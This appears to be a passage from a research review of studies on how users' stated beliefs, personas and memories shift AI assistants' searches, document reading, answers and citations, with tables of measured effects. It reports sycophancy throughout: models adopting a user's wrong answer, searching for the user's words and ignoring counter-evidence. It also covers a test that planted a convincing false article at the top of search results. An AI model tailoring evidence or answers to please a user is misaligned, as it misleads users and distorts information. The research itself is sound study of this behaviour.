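| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Most of this gap probably reflects relevance rather than politics. A question written from one passage is likely to ask about details that only that passage contains, and the model was told to cite the most relevant document. That would explain why most of the gap remains when the names are removed.

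The names may account for some of the rest. If the models only matched the question to the text, swapping the names would not change the gap. The swap hardly changed GPT-4o's gap, but Llama's fell from 0.39 to 0.20. By the same calculation as before, the names contribute about 0.10 of Llama's gap. This would happen if Llama tended to match right-leaning questions with right-leaning outlets, a preference that would change with the user. Dai and colleagues did not examine this pattern, and confirming it would take an experiment with identical questions and different personas.

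### The user's beliefs in health questions

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) varied what the user seemed to believe while keeping the evidence the same. The 49 health questions had known answers, such as whether the drug Dupixent can treat eczema, which it can. The user asked neutrally, implied the correct answer ("My doctor told me that..."), or implied the wrong one ("I've heard that... I don't believe that. Right?"). In the main experiment, the model received a single helpful or misleading document with the question. Another model then classified whether the answer agreed with the medical evidence.

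On the 27 general health questions, the user's framing mattered more with a harmful document than with a helpful one. The table shows the share of correct answers to these questions when the model received a harmful document written by a person.

| Model | User implies the correct answer | Neutral | User implies the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5 | 47.4% | 43.4% | 36.5% |
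| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32.0% | 36.0% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.1% | 33.7% | 22.9% |
| Phi-4 | 38.3% | 34.8% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6% | 38.3% | 26.3% |

The gap between the two framings is 30 points for the DeepSeek model and about 1 point for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the 22 questions about COVID-19, Claude was slightly more accurate when the user implied the wrong answer. These results are exceptions to the effect of framing that Amirshahi and colleagues describe as consistent across models and datasets. The margins of error are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if 175 documents were independent, although the documents answer only 27 questions.

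In five of the six models, the framing mattered even more when there was no document. Helpful documents reduced its effect. With no document, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the general health questions fell from 92.5 percent when the user implied the correct answer to 66.7 percent when the user implied the wrong one. With one helpful document, it fell only from 97.4 to 93.0 percent. In another experiment with ten passages, eight of them helpful, accuracy was close to 100 percent for most framings. When the model received one helpful and one misleading document, their order made little difference.

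The study shows that a model's answer can change with the user's framing when the evidence stays the same. It doesn't show that the citations change, because in the main experiment the model had only one document to cite and could reverse its answer while citing the same source. The framings also convey more than the user's belief. A doctor's opinion is itself evidence, and asking how a treatment works is different from asking whether it works. A remark about canvassing for progressive candidates is not evidence about voter ID laws, so its effect could be much smaller.

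A closer test would swap only the persona cue and record which way the citations lean. Swapping the outlets' names as well would show whether any difference in lean depends on the outlet named or on the text.

### What experiments with supplied documents miss

When the researcher supplies the documents, the model doesn't choose what to search for or which results to open, although a persona may have most of its effect on those choices. Song and colleagues reused results from the model's own searches, which makes the documents more realistic but still doesn't show whether another user's searches would have found different ones.

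The mix of documents can also determine whether a preference appears. In *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026), four models chose the ten most relevant references for a research paper from lists in which only the authors' names varied. When half the papers on a list were by men and half by women, no model significantly favored either. When a list had at least 30 papers and most were by men, three of the four models chose men's papers more often than their share of the list would predict. The study varied the authors' gender, not the user. If models treat outlets similarly, tests with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article could miss a bias that appears when most of a conservative user's results lean right. The model would then amplify the slant in the list even with no information about the user.

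Requiring a single citation may exaggerate a preference. When a CNN passage and a Fox passage support the same sentence, a model with a slight preference for CNN must leave out Fox. An assistant that can cite both might do so, and its lean score would then be zero. Short passages could also exaggerate a preference. Those in the citation experiment averaged about 89 words and differed in little except the outlet's name.

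Finally, these experiments don't show when the model chooses its source. It may read the articles, select which to rely on and then write the answer, or it may first write a claim from memory, or one likely to please the user, and then look for a document that supports it. If a model tells the conservative that voter ID laws barely affect turnout and tells the progressive that they reduce it, the citations will differ even if the model has no preference among outlets.

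A researcher could separate these possibilities by also holding the answer fixed. Under each persona cue, the model would receive the same finished answer and documents, and would only add the citations. If the citations still differed between the two users, the persona would be affecting the choice of source directly. If they differed only when the model wrote its own answers, the difference would come from the claims the model made, and hiding the outlets' names would do little to reduce the slant.

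## Full search runs in artificial document collections

Experiments with supplied documents leave out the search, and logs from commercial assistants show only parts of it. Researchers can observe a whole run by inventing a small world of people, events and documents and letting a model search it. They wrote every document, so they know which answer each one supports. As with a local index of real documents, the same query always returns the same results. A record of each run shows whether a user's remark changed the queries, the results, the documents the model opened or only the final answer, and other researchers can replay the run.

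Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, give three reasons for inventing documents instead of editing real ones. The model can't have learned the answer in training, the researcher knows which claims are false, and the researcher can change one feature while keeping everything else the same. Invented documents are less realistic, however, because fictional publishers have no reputation that could influence the model.

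### A wrong belief stated by the user

Xiao and Yu built 200 artificial document collections to test how a user's belief affects a search. Each collection has 19 to 29 documents, most only a sentence or two long. In one collection, the question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents from the time support the correct author, Dagny Vantiel, and three later ones credit Maren Corvane. The rest are unrelated.

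The model has two tools. One searches by keyword and returns the titles and short snippets of up to three documents, and the other opens a document in full. The model can make eight calls across both tools before it has to answer.

In half of the runs compared here, the user asks only the question, and in the other half the user adds, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The world, tools and budget stay the same. Xiao and Yu recorded whether the results included at least one document supporting the correct author, and whether the model opened one. They call these documents counter-evidence because they contradict the user's belief.

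The table shows how far each measure fell, in percentage points, when the user stated the wrong belief. Negative numbers are increases.

| Model | Accuracy | Counter-evidence surfaced | Counter-evidence opened | Where the problem appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | Finding it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | Finding it |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | Opening it |
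| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | After opening it |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | After opening it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | After opening it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | No detected loss |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | No detected loss |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | No detected loss |

Xiao and Yu left out a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because it returned many empty responses, and did so more often when the user stated no belief.

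Luna found counter-evidence in 76 percent of runs when the user stated no belief and in 20.5 percent when the user stated one. Since the search tool works the same way for both users, that drop must come from the queries. Qwen3-Next still found counter-evidence in 66 percent of runs with a stated belief, but opened it in 39 percent of those, compared with 77 percent when the user stated no belief.

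Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax usually opened the counter-evidence but still often gave the user's wrong answer. In runs where they opened it, the share of wrong answers naming the user's candidate rose from 5 to 18 percent for Haiku, from 1 to 25 percent for GLM-5 and from 23 to 45 percent for MiniMax. The same sentence from the user therefore affected query writing in some models and reading in others.

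### How the 20-point threshold assigns a stage

Xiao and Yu assign a model to a stage only if its accuracy loss is statistically detectable. They look for the earliest stage with a detectable drop of at least 20 points. They place the problem in finding evidence if surfacing shows such a drop, and in opening if only opening does. Models with a detectable accuracy loss but neither of these drops go into the last group, "after opening".

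Each model is labeled by its first large problem, though it may have others. The threshold for counting a problem as large matters for two models. Qwen3-Next had a detectable 9.5-point drop in surfacing, and MiniMax had a detectable 7-point drop in opening, but both drops fall below the threshold. Xiao and Yu found the same assignments with thresholds from 10 to 30 points. A threshold of 5 would change Qwen3-Next's label to finding evidence and MiniMax's to opening it.

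They also don't show how much each stage contributed to the accuracy loss. Luna found less counter-evidence and gave more wrong answers, but it might have given the user's wrong answer even with the right documents. A swap test would settle this by keeping the user's belief in the prompt but giving Luna the results it found when the belief was absent. The existing data suggest that the searches were the main problem. In the 41 runs where Luna opened counter-evidence with the belief in the prompt, it gave the user's wrong answer 12 percent of the time, and Sol never did in 66 such runs. But those runs may have been easier.

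### Searching for the user's words

With the belief, the share of Luna's queries that contained the wrong candidate's name rose from 14 to 79 percent, and Sol's share rose from 15 to 68 percent. Luna's searches also returned more documents for the wrong candidate than for the right one 84 percent of the time, up from 40 percent without the belief.

Xiao and Yu caution that their search tool matches keywords, so a query that repeats the name "Maren Corvane" favors documents containing it. They also gave the two sides separate vocabularies so that they could classify the queries. Each search returns three results, and three documents credit the wrong author, so one query could return only those documents. A model searching for the name because the user asked it to check would get the same results as one searching for support for the user's claim.

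Stating the correct answer raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, and Luna gained the most. Luna may simply search for whichever name the user mentions.

This weakens the comparison with political search. A larger page of results, or a search engine that matches by meaning, might return both sides for the same query. In tests with real news articles, partisan wording changed the lean of the results only slightly. A remark about canvassing for progressive candidates also contains no answer for the model to copy, so the model would have to derive a phrase such as "voter suppression" itself.

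### Telling the model to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu tested two instructions on six models while the user still stated the wrong belief. The first was to search for evidence against the model's leading hypothesis before answering, and the second was to open at least one source for each candidate the model had seen. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with no instruction.

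| Model | Search for counter-evidence: opened | Accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling the GPT models and Qwen3-Next to search for counter-evidence raised opening and accuracy by similar amounts. Telling them to read both sides helped less, perhaps because that instruction covers only candidates the model has already seen. If every result names Maren Corvane, the model has no other side to read. With this instruction, Qwen3-Next found counter-evidence 8 points less often, possibly because it used calls to open documents instead of searching.

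MiniMax opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points while opening almost the same amount of counter-evidence as before. That gain is larger than the 21.2 points it had lost when the user stated a belief, so the instruction probably did more than cancel the belief's effect. GLM-5 declined to choose an answer in about a fifth of runs whether or not the user stated a belief, and the instruction may have made it choose one more often. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, and they used the instructions only in runs where the user stated the wrong belief.

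A developer who tells an assistant to read both sides can't judge the result by counting the pages it opens. MiniMax would look better by that count even though its answers got worse.

### Result order and earlier searches

In the experiment on result order described earlier, Xiao and Yu found that most models adopted the wrong answer more often when the document supporting it came first. The effect was smallest for GLM-5, which refused to choose in 89 percent of runs, and largest for MiniMax. Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 runs where it opened the document supporting the right answer, but it adopted the wrong answer in 43 percent of the other 142 runs. MiniMax adopted the wrong answer 66 percent of the time even when it had opened the document supporting the right one.

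Shah and Ozgur ran a harsher test in fictional worlds with 15,476 articles in total. They inserted one convincing false article at the top of the first search's results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, and it made hardly any more tool calls than it did without the false article, although it had unlimited searches. In a small comparison, the accuracy of people using the same search tool fell from 98 to 93 percent. The experiment both added a false document and ranked it first, so ranking alone can't explain the drop.

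A model's earlier searches can also limit its later ones. Xiao and Yu gave models a history of ten unsuccessful searches, then counted how often they switched to a better strategy. Qwen3-Next switched in 23.5 percent of runs, compared with 87 percent after the neutral history described earlier. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often, and MiniMax showed no change. Whether the prompt described the earlier work as the model's own or as another assistant's made no detectable difference. An early search for "voter suppression" might similarly steer the rest of a run in some models.

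### Wrong hints in a larger collection

Pagadala and colleagues used a fixed collection of about 100,000 real documents, in which human reviewers had marked those containing each answer. In the main search runs, the conversation included a wrong answer before the search began. It was presented as a tentative guess, and the model had usually produced it itself. Two agents, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, then searched for up to 20 rounds on each of 100 questions.

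The hint raised the share of answers naming the wrong candidate from 2 to 10 percent for Qwen3.5 and from 3 to 21 percent for Nemotron. But Qwen3.5's retrieved pages differed no more between runs with and without the hint than between two runs without it. The overlap in the first 50 pages was 0.36 in both comparisons. With the hint, Qwen3.5 mentioned the candidate in its queries only 9 points more often, compared with 65 points for Luna. The large retrieval effect in the small fictional worlds may therefore not carry over to a bigger collection, but the studies also differ in models, questions, search engines and the speaker of the wrong answer, so they don't show which difference matters. Overlap also doesn't measure political lean, so a similar result with political pages would not rule out slant.

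The runs that ended with the hinted answer failed at different points. Of Qwen3.5's ten such runs, eight had the page with the right answer in their results, and three opened it. None of Nemotron's 21 runs found that page.

To separate these failures, Pagadala and colleagues intervened at each point:

| Change | Qwen3.5's accuracy | Nemotron's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Put the page with the answer first in the results | +22.0 points | +10.0 points |
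| Put the decisive passage in the prompt | +57.1 points | +26.0 points |

These figures come from only 25 or 26 questions per agent, and Nemotron's 10-point gain could be due to chance. Still, giving the model the passage helped more than ranking its page first, because the agents often did not open that page. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of relevant pages found by 8.6 points on average, but raised accuracy by only 0.5 points. If an assistant behaves the same way with political sources, adding missing outlets to its results may not change what it cites.

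In a separate test without search tools, Pagadala and colleagues gave the models the decisive passages and had the user insist on the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. Nemotron mostly agreed with the user. When gpt-oss abandoned a previously correct answer, it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

Scoring can produce a false effect too. In one check, all 800 responses were correct, but the scoring program counted answers as wrong if the model had added a source marker such as "[S1]". The model did this more often after a wrong hint, so the hint seemed to reduce the number of correct answers from 154 of 400 to none. Researchers studying citations need to check that a persona cue hasn't merely changed how the model formats them.

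### From a stated belief to a persona cue

A user who says "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane" has told the model what answer they expect. When a user only mentions the county Republican party, the model has to infer what they think about voter ID, and that inference then has to affect its work.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested these two kinds of information separately. They gave 13 models news-like scenarios about 450 policy dilemmas, with a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, both or neither. A model's sensitivity to opinions did not necessarily predict its sensitivity to identity. Together, the two generally moved answers less than the sum of their separate effects. So the three Claude models that resisted a wrong belief in the fictional worlds might still respond to a user's party,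 and Luna might not.

A user's stated opinion can affect a model's answers much more than other information about the user. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), which tested older models, when users stated an incorrect opinion, models agreed with it 63.7 percent of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points for any model.

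A profile can also strengthen the effect of a belief. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, put a one-paragraph description of the user before a message containing a questionable claim. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, and the user's own profile had a smaller effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. Because every message contained a claim, the experiment doesn't show how a profile affects answers to plain questions.

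There is some evidence that personal details can change a model's tool calls even when the calls don't repeat words from those details. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored irrelevant traits in memory, such as a habit of skimming novels, and then gave the model a professional task. In one example, the model chose a quick check of a product catalog instead of a thorough one. When the researchers removed words that the memories shared with the tool's settings, 85 percent of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 percent in GPT-5.4. A model also writes search queries as part of a tool call, so a persona could change a query without any of its words appearing there. But the researchers selected their scenarios to produce the strongest effect they could, and none involved political searches.

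*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* recommends testing several cues before drawing a conclusion, because the form of a cue can change the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that using a different cue for the same group can change an estimate by as much as the difference between groups. The cues in a fictional-world experiment on personas would need to include at least a party label, an unrelated remark about volunteering and a longer conversation.

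### Accuracy and citations

Xiao and Yu measured whether answers were correct, not which documents the models cited. The GPT results bear most directly on citations, since a model can't properly cite a page it never found. MiniMax, by contrast, could have cited the counter-evidence and still agreed with the user.

The sources a model retrieves can also change while its accuracy stays the same. When the prompt included the wrong belief, 29 percent of Opus 5's queries contained the user's candidate, compared with 16 percent when it didn't. The share of its searches that returned more documents for that candidate than against it rose from 39 to 46 percent. These changes may be due to chance, but a similar change in political searches could alter the citations even if every answer stayed accurate.

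*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* comes closer to testing how a persona cue affects citations. In 3,000 runs with the setup described earlier, six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. A memory that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. This may be legitimate tailoring, because the user had expressed a preference.

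A memory that the user was a Republican also shifted citations to the right, as did a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media, though neither is a request for right-leaning sources. The memory about distrust also increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points, though this varied a lot between models. Since the search results were the same for every user, the memories must have changed how the models used them. In an ordinary search, the same memories could also change the queries.
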